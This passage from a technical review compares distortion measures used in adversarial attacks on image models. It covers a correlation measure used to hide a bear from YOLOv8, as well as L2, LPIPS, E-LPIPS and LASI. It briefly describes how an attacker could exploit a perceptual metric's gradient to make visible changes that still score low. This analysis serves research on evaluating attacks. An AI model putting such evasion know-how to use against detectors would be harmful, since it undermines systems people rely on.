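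D = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Pham and colleagues reject L∞ because it ignores how a change affects neighbouring pixels, and PSNR because it matches human vision poorly. They avoid SSIM because it takes longer to compute. However, their own measure ignores neighbours as well. Moving the same pairs of pixel values to other positions would leave D unchanged. For noise that is unrelated to the picture, D depends only on the noise's L2 size s and the image's standard deviation σ:

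D = 1 − 1 / √(1 + s²/σ²)

In a photograph with a standard deviation of 56 grey levels, a D of 10% corresponds to an L2 of about 27/255. Pham and colleagues report success rates above 80% at this level of distortion, but the noise would be nearly three times BlackCAtt's limit of 10/255.

In one example, Pham and colleagues hid a bear from five sizes of the detector YOLOv8. The correlation between the altered image and the original fell from 0.9996 for the smallest model to 0.9436 for the largest, which corresponds to a rise in L2 from roughly 1.6/255 to 20/255 under the same assumptions. They describe their noise as imperceptible to people but also say it becomes more visible on the larger models. They report no test with viewers.

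### Choosing between L2 and a perceptual measure

L2 needs no trained model, so anyone who computes it gets the same answer. LPIPS scores are harder to compare because they depend on the network used. *AEROBLADE* mainly uses VGG16, while Winter and colleagues use AlexNet. Navaratnarajah and colleagues say only that their features come from a pretrained network, so their LPIPS limit of 0.05 may not be on the same scale as the values of 0.2 and 0.3.

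L2 also allows proofs, such as the certificates that Chiang and colleagues computed for detectors. A proof for an LPIPS limit would require a bound on how another neural network's features respond to the change. L2's advantage is limited in practice because the certified radius is tiny. Nobody would see a change that faint if it were spread over the image, and the guarantee doesn't cover the sizes at which L2 poorly predicts what people notice.

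The evidence for perceptual measures is the viewers' choices that Zhang and colleagues collected, and no such evidence supports L2. But those choices don't guarantee that LPIPS works well on images made to cause errors in neural networks. LPIPS is computed from a neural network, so an attacker could follow its gradient to find changes that people notice but that get a low LPIPS score. *E-LPIPS* combines scores over many random transformations of the images to make the measure more robust.

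*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) presents LASI, a measure that doesn't use a trained network. LASI solves a weighted least-squares problem for the images being compared and uses the results in place of network features. An attacker has no trained weights to exploit, but could still search for visible changes that get a low LASI score.
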